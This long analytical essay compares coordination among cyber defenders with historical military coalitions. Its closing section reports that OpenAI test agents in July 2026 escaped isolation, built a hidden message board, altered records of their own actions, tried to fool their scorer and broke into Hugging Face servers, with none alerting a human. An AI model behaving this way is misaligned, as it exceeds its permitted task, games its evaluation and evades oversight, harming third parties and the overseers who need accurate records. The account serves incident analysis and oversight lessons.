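Telling more vendors in advance lets more sites update on the first day but makes a leak more likely. Suppose each of 100 vendors supplies 1 percent of the world's PHP sites. A site whose vendor knew in advance can update as soon as the fix comes out, while the others need three more days. Each vendor told in advance has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the secret.

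If all 100 know, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. Telling them can still be the better choice if the fix is nearly ready, because a leak might then leave every site exposed for only one day before an early release. The average exposure would be 0.63 days per site, compared with three days if the team told nobody. If the fix still needs ten days of work, the average exposure from telling everyone is 6.3 days, and the team should keep quiet.

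These figures are invented, but they suggest that a team should keep the group small while developing a fix and enlarge it shortly before release. In October the first leak came about 23 hours before the release, which limited the damage. The same leak in August would have exposed most of the web for weeks.

Secrecy is less useful when defenders can protect themselves without the fix. Two days after the emergency release, the PHP team published a warning about a third, related flaw and told users which setting to turn off. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* that an attack needed a very unlikely combination of settings, so the team left the fix for a routine release.

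AI probably makes long embargoes riskier. If Lorenc's account is right, one night's work with an AI model and a hint that something was wrong with PHP were enough to find a flaw that had been there since 2012. An adversary with many agents might be able to find an embargoed flaw without stealing the report, just by noticing that a hundred companies were suddenly working on the same program.

### Checking the source

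A *digital signature* lets a recipient check who sent a report and whether anyone has changed it. The sender signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Signatures make impersonation much harder, which is especially useful among AI agents, since any program can claim to be another. If each report also listed the reports it was based on, recipients could avoid counting repeats of one report as independent confirmation.

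But a signature doesn't make a report true, and the Illinois center would have signed its false report about the pump. Members also have to protect their keys and replace stolen ones. Signing conflicts with the anonymity that persuades many victims to report, unless a hub checks the victim's identity and signs for the victim.

A channel can also give each member a reputation based on past accuracy. One simple score is (correct reports + 1) / (all reports + 2), which starts a newcomer at 50 percent. An adversary can send 98 accurate but unimportant reports, reach 99 percent, and then use that trust to spread one damaging lie. Reputation scores can also discourage honest members from sending early, uncertain warnings, because a member that waits for proof is wrong less often.

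*Vetting* means checking members before they join or reports before they go out. Calif got the PHP team's attention quickly because it had a working demonstration. Requiring a demonstration from everyone would keep out most junk reports, but it would also keep out reports from a small firm that has noticed something odd and can't explain it. Vetting also adds to the warning lag.

A channel can have tiers, so that only a small group sees the most sensitive reports. This limits both leaks and false entries, and a hub can give each member a slightly different copy to help trace a leak. However, everyone outside the group gets less warning. For example, a small web host left out of the PHP embargo learned of the flaws at the same time as the attackers.

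### Agreeing when some members lie

Even a vetted group may contain a member that an adversary controls, and that member can tell different people different things. This is particularly dangerous when everyone has to act at the same time, as when several firms remove an intruder from a shared supplier. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members for the honest ones to reach agreement despite f liars.

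In a channel with three members, one liar can prevent the other two from reliably agreeing on what to do. Suppose firm A tells firm B to act tonight, and firm C tells B that A said to wait. Either A gave them different instructions or C is lying, and B can't tell which.

With a fourth firm, D, the honest firms can follow the majority of the reports they receive. Each firm passes on what A told it. If A is honest and D lies, B hears "tonight" from A and C and "wait" from D, so it acts tonight, as does C. If A is the liar and tells B and C "tonight" but D "wait", then B, C and D each have two reports of "tonight" and one of "wait", so they all act tonight, although the instruction came from a liar.

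The result assumes that the group knows exactly who its members are, that every member can message every other directly and tell who sent each message, and that messages arrive within a known time. If members sign their messages, so that C can't misquote A, the group can cope with more liars. But if messages may take arbitrarily long, the group needs 3f + 1 members even with signatures, because nobody can tell a silent liar from an honest member with a slow connection.

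Practical protocols for such networks, like the one Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published in 1999, rely on large majorities. A group of ten that may contain three liars needs seven votes for a decision. Any two sets of seven members overlap in at least four, so at least one honest member belongs to both, and that member won't vote for two contradictory decisions. The seven honest members can also decide without the liars' votes. However, these protocols require many messages. If every member of a group of 100 writes to all the others, each round takes 9,900 messages, which is easy for computers but impractical if a lawyer has to approve each one.

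These protocols make honest members agree, but the members can still agree on something false. If all ten had examined Olympic Destroyer and believed the forged record, they would have unanimously blamed North Korea. A group may also exceed its limit on liars all at once. A group of 100 can tolerate 33 liars, but if 40 members use the same AI model to check their reports and an adversary learns how to fool it, the adversary controls more votes than the protocol can withstand.

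## Coalitions against a single commander: Napoleon, 1918 and 1944

Real allied armies, like the imaginary generals in Lamport, Shostak and Pease's problem, have often had to agree on when to attack without trusting one another. Allies at war already know who the enemy is, but they usually have trouble with the last of the four steps, acting together, because a government that puts its army under a foreign general may lose both the army and its own influence over the peace terms.

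### Austria and Russia in 1805

In 1805 Austria and Russia went to war against Napoleon with British money and no common commander. Austria sent its largest army to Italy, where it hoped to regain territory. A smaller army of about 70,000 men under Karl Mack entered Bavaria to wait for the Russians. Napoleon both ruled France and commanded its army, so he needed nobody's consent to march about 200,000 men from the Channel coast to the Danube in six weeks. He surrounded Mack at Ulm. When Mack surrendered on October 20, the nearest Russian army was still about 150 miles away.

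The allies had good reasons to wait. The Austrian army in Italy was on its way back, and Prussia had promised to join the war if Napoleon rejected its peace terms by mid-December. Mikhail Kutuzov, the Russian commander, wanted to retreat towards these reinforcements, but Tsar Alexander was with the army and overruled him. On December 2 the allies attacked at Austerlitz with about 85,000 men against Napoleon's 73,000. An Austrian officer had written the battle plan in German, and some Russian commanders received a translation only that morning.

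Napoleon won overwhelmingly. Austria made peace within the month, and Prussia came to terms with him instead of fighting. When Prussia went to war in 1806, it lost most of its army before the Russians could help. Together the three powers could have fielded far more men than Napoleon, but he never had to fight them all at once.

### A rule for fighting Napoleon

By the summer of 1813 Napoleon had lost an army in Russia and raised another, which had beaten the Russians and Prussians twice that spring. During a truce that began in June, Russian, Prussian and Swedish leaders met at Trachenberg, a palace in Silesia. They agreed that any allied army that met Napoleon himself would retreat, while the others attacked his flanks, his supply lines and the marshals who commanded the rest of his troops. Austria accepted a version of the plan and joined the war in August.

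The allies then had about 512,000 men in the field against Napoleon's 443,000. Karl von Schwarzenberg, an Austrian, led the largest army, of about 230,000 men. Gebhard von Blücher, a Prussian, had about 105,000, and Crown Prince Charles John of Sweden, a former marshal of Napoleon's, had about 125,000. Each army mixed troops from at least two countries, which made it harder for any ruler to take his men home.

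Napoleon could be in only one place, and his marshals were used to following his detailed orders. Between August 23 and September 6, the allies beat four of his subordinates in separate battles. Whenever Napoleon marched against Blücher, Blücher withdrew, and Napoleon's men wore themselves out going back and forth. The plan would have been much less useful against an adversary that could put a copy of its best general in charge of every army.

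The allies suffered their worst defeat when they broke their own rule. In late August Schwarzenberg advanced on Dresden, believing that Napoleon was elsewhere. Napoleon returned on August 26, and while the allied leaders at headquarters argued about whether to withdraw, the attack went ahead under the original orders. The allies lost about 38,000 men in two days.

In October all the allied armies closed in on Leipzig. On the first day of the battle, October 16, about 200,000 allied soldiers faced some 180,000 of Napoleon's. By October 18 the allies had more than 300,000 men there, while Napoleon had received fewer than 20,000 reinforcements. He lost about 70,000 men, including prisoners, and retreated to France.

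Schwarzenberg was nominally in charge of the whole campaign, but three monarchs travelled with his headquarters. Before the battle he wanted to send the Russian guards into marshy ground between two rivers. The tsar told him that he could do as he liked with the Austrians but that the Russians would go elsewhere. Charles John, who wanted to spare his Swedish troops, didn't arrive until October 18.

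Napoleon's side was less united than it looked, because many of his soldiers came from German states that had joined him under pressure. Bavaria changed sides a week before the Battle of Leipzig, and most of the Saxon troops did so during it. Napoleon's forces had a single commander but did not all share his aims, so part of the allied success came from divisions on his side.

### The treaty that held the coalition together

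The allies invaded France in the winter of 1814 and began to disagree about their aims. Blücher and the tsar wanted to march on Paris and remove Napoleon. Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, feared that a complete victory would make Russia too powerful, and Schwarzenberg advanced slowly. The two main armies separated, and Blücher let his corps spread out along the roads.

The Trachenberg rule was not much help here, because an army can wear down an enemy by retreating but can't take a capital that way. In the six days from February 10, Napoleon beat Blücher's corps one after another with about 30,000 men, and Blücher lost at least 16,000. Napoleon then turned on Schwarzenberg, who persuaded a council of war at Troyes on February 22 to agree to a withdrawal despite Russian and Prussian objections, and Blücher went north on his own.

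In March, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia signed the Treaty of Chaumont. Each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace. Britain would pay the other three £5 million that year, and the alliance would last 20 years. The treaty removed each government's fear that the others would settle with Napoleon and leave it to fight alone, but it didn't give Schwarzenberg any more authority over Blücher.

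Later that month Cossacks captured a letter from Napoleon to his wife describing his plan to draw the allies away from Paris. The allies marched on the city instead and entered it on March 31. Napoleon abdicated a week later. War on the Rocks attributes the coalition's eventual cohesion to the allies' agreement that Napoleon threatened their existence, and notes that their political leaders kept interfering with the battlefield commander even then. But the allies also had far more men than Napoleon by 1814, so the treaty wasn't the only reason they won.

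### How much could Foch order?

Britain and France entered the First World War disagreeing over command. *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions* (Cappella Zielinski and Grauer, 2022) reports that Joseph Joffre, the French commander, believed he commanded every allied soldier in the theatre. Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, had told his own commander in France, Sir John French, "your command is entirely an independent one". Britain had few reserves and an empire to garrison. In September 1914 Joffre repeatedly visited Sir John's headquarters to plead for help with a counter-attack on the Marne, and the argument delayed the attack. Sir John followed Joffre's lead once the battle began, but reclaimed his independence afterwards.

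The position was roughly the same at the start of 1918. The allies had set up a council to direct the war, and it proposed a shared reserve of about 30 divisions. The British and French commanders, Douglas Haig and Philippe Pétain, declined to contribute, preferring a private promise to help each other.

On March 21, Germany attacked the British near the point where the two armies met, hoping to win before large numbers of Americans arrived. The private promise soon came under strain because Pétain wanted to protect Paris and Haig needed to protect the Channel ports. If each fell back towards the place he was protecting, a gap would open between their armies. On March 26, at Doullens, the two governments asked the French general Ferdinand Foch to coordinate their armies. Haig, who had resisted a shared reserve, now supported Foch's appointment as a way to get French help.

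A second agreement at Beauvais on April 3 gave Foch the "strategic direction" of operations, and the Americans joined it. Each national commander kept tactical control of his own army and could appeal to his government if he thought an order endangered his army. Foch had only a small staff and no power to dismiss Haig or the American commander, John Pershing, so he relied heavily on persuasion.

In August, Foch wanted Haig to continue an attack east of Amiens after it had slowed, but Haig refused and Foch gave way. The same month, Foch proposed dividing the American forces between French-led operations, but Pershing insisted on keeping his army together. *Successful Military Coalitions* (Morey, 2018) explains that the American government feared that having its troops fight under foreign officers would hurt morale and reduce its share of the credit. During the spring emergency, Pershing had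 let divisions fight in British and French sectors only after he was assured that he would get them back.

Foch's limited powers still made a difference, because he could move reserves across the boundary between the armies. But the same powers meant that his mistakes could affect every army. In May he expected the next German attack in the north and kept French reserves there. The Germans struck on the Aisne instead and reached the Marne within days. Pétain complained about Foch's handling of the reserves, and in June the French government took away Pétain's right of appeal, though Haig and Pershing kept theirs.

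From September 26 to 29 the allies opened one large attack a day, each in a different part of the front, so the Germans couldn't move reserves from one to meet the next. Morey sees that autumn's offensives as evidence of what unified command can do. But the allies might well have won under the old arrangement, though probably later, because the Germans had lost hundreds of thousands of men in their own attacks that spring and about two million American soldiers had reached France by the armistice in November.

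### Eisenhower and his subordinates in 1944

Britain and the United States unified their command much earlier in the Second World War. From 1942 the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the heads of both countries' armed forces or their representatives, chose where to fight and allocated ships and troops. They gave orders to a single commander in each theatre, who had officers from both countries on his staff. In February 1944 they directed Dwight Eisenhower to invade Europe and destroy Germany's armed forces.

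But Eisenhower did not control the heavy bombers. Their commanders, Arthur Harris and Carl Spaatz, thought they could do more by bombing German cities and industry. Eisenhower wanted them to attack railways in France to slow German reinforcements on their way to the beaches, and he threatened to resign over this. In April the Combined Chiefs gave him "direction" of the bombers, which he kept until September. They chose that word because the British objected to "command". Churchill still worried about French civilian deaths, but Roosevelt refused to overrule Eisenhower. By June the bombing had badly damaged the French railway network.

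Bernard Montgomery, the British general who led the ground forces in Normandy, was harder for Eisenhower to manage. Eisenhower took over direct control of the ground war on September 1, as planned. Montgomery thought this was a mistake and argued that most of the supplies should go to a single thrust into northern Germany under one ground commander, preferably himself. Eisenhower kept advancing along the whole front, but gave Montgomery much of what he wanted for an airborne attack in the Netherlands that month. The attack failed to secure the last bridge, at Arnhem.

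In December, after a German offensive had split the American front, Eisenhower temporarily put two American armies under Montgomery. Montgomery then wrote to him again to demand permanent control of the ground campaign. Eisenhower drafted a message asking the Combined Chiefs to choose between them. Montgomery's chief of staff heard about it and persuaded him to apologise. Eisenhower couldn't simply dismiss Britain's most famous general, but he could force the two governments to choose. Both men knew the governments would choose Eisenhower, because the United States by then supplied most of the troops.

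The allies also withheld information from their own partners. Charles de Gaulle, who led the Free French, learned of the invasion plan only on June 4, two days before the landings, because the British and Americans feared leaks. The Soviet Union was never under the same command, and they never told it how much German radio traffic they were reading.

### Who commanded the Germans?

All German forces in France ultimately answered to Hitler, but no one below him could direct the whole defence. Gerd von Rundstedt commanded in the west. Erwin Rommel, who led the armies along the northern coast, was formally his subordinate but could appeal directly to Hitler. The air force and navy in France reported to their own chiefs in Germany, and the navy controlled many of the coastal guns.

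Rommel wanted the tank divisions close to the beaches, because he expected Allied aircraft to stop them from moving later. Rundstedt and his tank commander wanted to keep them together inland for a large counter-attack. Although Hitler was a dictator with undisputed authority, he made much the same kind of compromise that people blame on committees. He gave three divisions to Rommel, sent three to southern France and placed four in a reserve that nobody could move without the high command's permission.

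Before dawn on June 6, Rundstedt's headquarters ordered two of the reserve divisions towards Normandy and asked for approval. The high command stopped the divisions. Rundstedt later complained that the only troops he could move freely were the guards at his own gate. Hitler was asleep, and permission came only at about four in the afternoon. By then the morning clouds that might have hidden the tanks from Allied aircraft had cleared.

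Earlier release might not have stopped the landings, since the Allies were vastly superior in the air and at sea. But the half-day delay had the same effect as a long warning lag between separate defenders, because the people who knew about the attack had to wait for someone who didn't.

### One false picture

Hitler's control of the reserves also made German beliefs about the invasion unusually important. In Operation Fortitude, the Allies tried to convince the Germans that the main landing would come near Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, and that another force threatened Norway. They invented an army group in southeast England and put George Patton, a famous general, in charge of it. Radio operators sent fake messages for it, and dummy landing craft stood in for its ships.

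British intelligence had caught or recruited every German agent it knew of in Britain and used many of them to send false reports. The most trusted was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo, who had invented a network of more than two dozen sub-agents. Allied deception officers controlled Garbo's reports, those of other agents and the radio messages, but to the Germans these seemed to come from separate sources that confirmed one another. By early June German intelligence believed there were nearly 80 divisions in Britain, when there were just over 50.

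The deception continued after the landings. On June 9 Garbo reported that Normandy was a diversion and that Patton's force was still waiting to attack. The German high command soon halted a tank division on its way to Normandy, although other reports may have contributed to that decision. Much of the German army near Calais stayed there until late July. The British were reading German messages, so they could check whether the deception was working.

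If each German commander had controlled his own tanks and judged the evidence for himself, none would have had to wait for Hitler's permission, and some tanks might have gone to Normandy sooner. But the commanders would still have had a false picture of the Allies' plans, because they relied on largely the same intelligence. Rundstedt had expected a landing near Calais before Fortitude began, and Rommel also took the threat of a second landing seriously.

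### The coalition that failed to finish Frederick

Allies don't always learn to cooperate in time. In the Seven Years' War, which began in 1756, Austria, France, Russia and Sweden fought Frederick the Great of Prussia. Their combined population was well over ten times Prussia's. Frederick was both king and commander, and he could march his main army from one enemy to the next.

On August 12, 1759, a Russian army and an Austrian corps defeated Frederick at Kunersdorf, about 50 miles from Berlin. He had gone into battle with about 50,000 men and lost some 19,000, and that night he could gather only a few thousand. He considered killing himself. But the victors didn't march on Berlin. Pyotr Saltykov, the Russian commander, had lost many men in two battles that summer and thought it was the Austrians' turn to fight. Leopold von Daun, the main Austrian commander, was worried about his supplies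 and more interested in recovering Silesia, which Frederick had taken from Austria. The delay gave Frederick time to rebuild his army.

The Russian empress Elizabeth died in January 1762. Her successor, Peter III, admired Frederick and made peace with him within months, and the war ended the next year with Frederick still holding Silesia.

Frederick's sole command only partly explains his survival. Britain helped pay his soldiers and largely financed an army in western Germany that kept the French busy. He was also very lucky that Elizabeth of Russia died when she did. A single commander over the allies might have ordered the march on Berlin in 1759, but he couldn't have kept Russia in the war in 1762, when its new ruler wanted Frederick to win.

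### Do coalitions win more often?

Historians can choose cases that suit their argument, so political scientists have also compared large numbers of wars and battles. Morey's *Military coalitions and the outcome of interstate wars* (2016) found that coalitions were more likely to win wars between 1816 and 2007 than states that fought outside one. *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (Graham, Gartzke and Fariss, 2015) examined wars from 1816 to 2000 and found that democracies tend to win mostly because they fight in larger coalitions.

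The results for individual battles are similar. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer collected data on 492 major battles between 1900 and 2003, and found that coalitions won almost 54 percent of theirs, compared with 45 percent for armies that fought alone. The advantage disappears if battles involving American forces are left out. Experience of fighting together seems to make a larger difference. Coalitions in which at least two partners had recently fought together won nearly 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for new partners. Some of that gap may arise because coalitions that lose their first battle badly don't fight a second.

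Morey's 2018 study examines whether a coalition's type of command affects its chance of victory. It covers 188 sides in wars since 1816 and sorts coalitions into three types. In the loosest, states agree on a plan and then command their own forces. A *joint command* has a committee or several commanders at the top, and a *unified command* has a single commander. The table shows how many coalitions of each type Morey lists and the statistical model's predicted chance of victory for each type when other factors are equal.

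| Command | Coalitions listed | Predicted chance of victory |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 21% |
| Independent commands | 3 | 33% |
| Joint command | 10 | 49% |
| Unified command | 17 | 63% |

The model also implies that dividing the same strength among more states is a disadvantage. Each step down the table roughly doubles the odds of winning, but each additional undemocratic state cuts them by more than a third. Three undemocratic states with independent commands would therefore have odds about a fifth lower than those of a single state with their combined strength. Under a unified command, their odds would be about three times that state's. This doesn't contradict Graham and colleagues, because real partners usually bring extra strength.

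These estimates are much less certain than they look. The differences between one type and the next aren't statistically significant, although the difference between a unified command and no coalition is. Only three coalitions had independent commands, and two of those were Arab coalitions that fought Israel, so the 33 percent is weak evidence about loose coalitions in general. The study also classifies each coalition by the most integrated command it ever had. The allies on the Western Front therefore count as unified, although Foch was in charge for less than eight months of a war that lasted more than four years, and Haig could still refuse him. A coalition that survives for years has more time to unify, so some of the apparent benefit of unity may be a result of survival.

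The published version, Morey's *Centralized command and coalition victory* (2020), reaches the same conclusion, but other researchers doubt that more central control is always better. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2020), in *Organizing for performance*, argue that the command structure has to suit what each partner contributes and discourage partners from leaving the fighting to others. Mahoney (2023), in *How Friends Fight*, studied coalition wars from 1900 to 2003 and found that shared command institutions improved strategy when partners had similar bargaining power but hampered it when they didn't. This weakens the case for treating 1944 as a general model, since partners are rarely as well matched as Britain and the United States were in 1942.

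A bigger problem is that states choose which wars to join. Suppose there are 100 wars in which a state might attract partners. The state has a 70 percent chance of winning in half of them and a 30 percent chance in the other half. If partners join 40 of the promising wars and only 10 of the others, coalitions would win 62 percent of their wars and states fighting alone would win 38 percent, even if the partners contributed nothing.

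In a study of international disputes from 1816 to 2014, Ruggiero estimates that countries tend to join the stronger side. Morey found in 2016 that coalitions still had an advantage after statistical corrections for this tendency. Those corrections depend on assumptions about why states join, and a government's private view of who is winning is hard to measure. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, even if coalitions do have one.

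Raw totals can also overstate a coalition's power. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025) argues that a coalition is less powerful than the sum of its members because partners compete and leave the effort to one another. It estimates how hard countries try and uses the results to test, for example, whether the United States would have changed the course of the world wars by joining earlier.

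### A plan instead of a commander

If states won't accept a common commander, they can sometimes agree on a few rules and leave everything else to each army. The Trachenberg plan worked partly because a general could follow it without asking anyone. He usually knew from scouts and prisoners whether Napoleon was nearby, and if Napoleon was, the general had a selfish reason to retreat. The allies could also wait, since they were gaining men over time.

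In 1815 neither Wellington nor Blücher had authority over the other, but they agreed in advance on how each would help the other, depending on where Napoleon attacked. According to Small Wars Journal, Wellington would not have fought at Waterloo without the promise of Prussian support. Blücher had lost a battle two days earlier and could have retreated towards Germany, but he marched to Waterloo instead. Stalin promised an offensive to coincide with the 1944 landings in France, and the Soviet attack in Belarus that June made it much harder for Germany to move troops west. The two fronts were far enough apart that the armies needed to agree on little more than the timing.

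A plan is less useful when events don't follow it. In 1948 several Arab states agreed to attack Israel from different directions so that it couldn't reinforce every front at once. According to Morey, the plan broke down before the fighting started, and Israel was able to fight its opponents more or less separately. No one had the authority to write a new plan. The allies had the same difficulty at Dresden, where they had a rule for what to do when Napoleon arrived but couldn't cancel an attack quickly enough to follow it.

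Rules can also fail if the enemy learns them. A French general who knew about the Trachenberg plan could have made an allied army retreat by spreading a rumour that Napoleon had arrived.

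## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 began with no plan and no commander, and OpenAI had meant each of them to work alone. Less than three days after one of them opened an improvised message board, hundreds were attacking the same company. The people who might have stopped them worked for several companies, and OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May.

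*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research; both are AI safety organisations. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26.

### How isolated agents found each other

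OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95 percent of the agents that later took part in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

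Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These make up 22 percent of all the tasks, but 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks kept looking for other ways to pass, and some noticed traces of other agents in a store of software packages they all used.

At about 23:00 UTC on July 8, one agent began using the store as a message board and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Over those days, agents got past the barriers meant to isolate them and altered some records of their own actions.

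Giving every pair of 1,200 agents its own channel would have required nearly 720,000 channels. The board served as a hub, much like an ISAC, but it had no staff to check reports or remove names. Any agent could read a message as soon as another posted it.

### How order arose

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer, so they wanted a general way to fool the scorer.

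Such a method would have helped all the agents, and no agent lost anything if another passed. They therefore had much less to lose by sharing than the payments company, whose rivals might take its customers.

About ten hours after the board's first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of its name. The founder passed its notes to the new agent, which decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. While PHASEONE[big] was active, it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from around 20 percent on July 9 to about 5 percent by July 11.

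Agents that accepted assignments from PHASEONE[big] often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 15 to 50 percent. Nobody had appointed PHASEONE[big], and it had no way to punish an agent that ignored it, so it had a lot of influence over other agents but didn't really command them.

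The agents also developed rules. They used "hold" to tell others to wait, "veto" to block a proposal, and "owner" for the agent with the final say over a shared resource. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared and its owner stopped responding. Another agent had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what the team had done before, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

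One agent stopped another from emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data. It vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access.

Some experiments could make an agent fail its own task. PHASEONE[big] told long-running agents to recruit volunteers, usually ones with little budget left. One volunteer promised to run a test that might crash it, and then to report back. It never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the test. When another volunteer tried to delay, an agent urged it to keep its promise because the result could save hundreds of others.

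Many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer, so they had less to lose than a firm that reveals a break-in. Still, at least one volunteer with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early. The investigators noticed none of the free riding that the economic models predict.

Agents were looking for a way to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face because they hoped private data there would show how the scorer worked. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face logins and posted them to the board. At 04:38 the next morning, agents got confidential data out of a Hugging Face server, and 26 minutes later credentials from that server were on the board. Other agents then became leaders and divided the work into "lanes".

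About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI.

Hardly any agents refused to take part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, some asked whether it was ethical, and one decided to stay out. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried, and no agents changed sides.

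### Where order failed

PHASEONE[big] complained early on that there were "too many duplicate efforts". The main list of messages had become so long that reading it was a burden, so agents needed personal mailboxes, which they invented at least twice. Nobody used the first one, created on July 9. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, and the first clear case of an agent copying it came about eight hours after that.

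Agents also broke the rules they had made. One said that many others were violating a hold. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold, so its next job would have run the wrong program. A third announced a risky step but gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto it, which made the veto nearly useless, and it went ahead when nobody replied.

For most of the period, any agent could post under any name. The first clear complaint came only on the fifth day, July 13, when an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered something it hadn't intended. Within about half an hour, an agent introduced digital signatures. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. Wijk and colleagues also found an agent that seemed to act on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

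False forecasts also spread. The agents' workspaces sometimes restarted in waves, and agents tried to predict the next one. One agent told a team to prepare for a restart at a particular time, but none came. Another made a similar wrong forecast and persuaded others to hurry their experiments.

The agents' most wasteful mistake was about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist. The board gave them much the same view of the situation, but that view was wrong, as the Germans' was in 1944.

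At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. The investigators think something outside the agents shut them down, but they don't know what. The eleven most important coordinators were all gone by early that morning, and activity fell sharply. This is only weak evidence that the group depended on its leaders, because many ordinary agents disappeared at the same time and the agents had learned little about the scorer from the attack.

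OpenAI's report says the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. That is true of the break-in, but Wijk and colleagues found that by July 13 the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Some experiments needed a group because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so only the others could learn from what happened next.

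### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

OpenAI's agents had built message boards before. During a training run on May 12, an agent left a note asking whether anyone had a missing file, and other agents soon found the note and began to reply. The table lists what OpenAI says its staff noticed between then and the attack.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
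| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| July 5 | The software store had crashed, and agents had gained an administrator's control of it | Took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 6 | A previously unknown flaw in the store's software | Told JFrog, the software's maker, and switched to a clean copy |
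| July 7 | – | Restarted the tests |

By June 27, some people at OpenAI knew that supposedly isolated agents were writing to one another. But even after July 5, the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the board or did not understand its significance. The responders fixed the flaw, and the clean copy erased the old messages. As far as the report shows, nobody asked whether the agents would build another board.

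OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety and security incidents and can take several specialist teams to recognise. The company also monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents more closely than that of agents in research tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

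This resembles what happened at the CIA and the FBI before September 11, when people had the important facts but didn't realise who needed them. OpenAI also had the advantage of being a single company, so its staff didn't have to worry about giving a secret to a competitor.

Reluctance may also have played a part. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report from September 29. According to the report, two employees told executives months before the incident that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The *Times* saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously, and the opening doesn't say whether they knew about the message boards.

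OpenAI's report doesn't discuss these warnings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report gives essentially none of the OpenAI employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff in June misunderstood the danger or felt pressure to keep the test running.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI fired safety staff who had worked on the investigation. In a public letter, three former employees responded to allegations about their firings, and OpenAI answered with a statement and an internal memo.

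### What Hugging Face found alone

Hugging Face's own monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the company shut OpenAI's agents out on July 13. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were working through a Modal customer's account. OpenAI's staff hadn't yet noticed that their agents were attacking anyone.

Hugging Face then used AI agents to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions in hours instead of days, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. Safeguards on commercial AI models misclassified the evidence as an attack and blocked the analysis, so the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company also hired outside investigators and told law enforcement about the break-in.

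Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but did not name OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on July 19, after agents had broken into more of OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because the attackers had used them. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's software store.

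Each company had part of the information needed to make the connection. OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face first saw that address, so it is unclear whether they could have made the connection on July 17. A routine exchange of indicators might have been enough, if each had known what to send and to whom.

The companies learned of the danger at different times. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw on July 6, and Hugging Face contacted Modal on July 13. Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's role on July 20. The agents had also misused an account at a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", but the report doesn't give the date when OpenAI told that company.

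### Which side was slower?

| What happened | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents share credentials from a Hugging Face server | July 11, 04:38 | July 11, 05:04 | 26 minutes |
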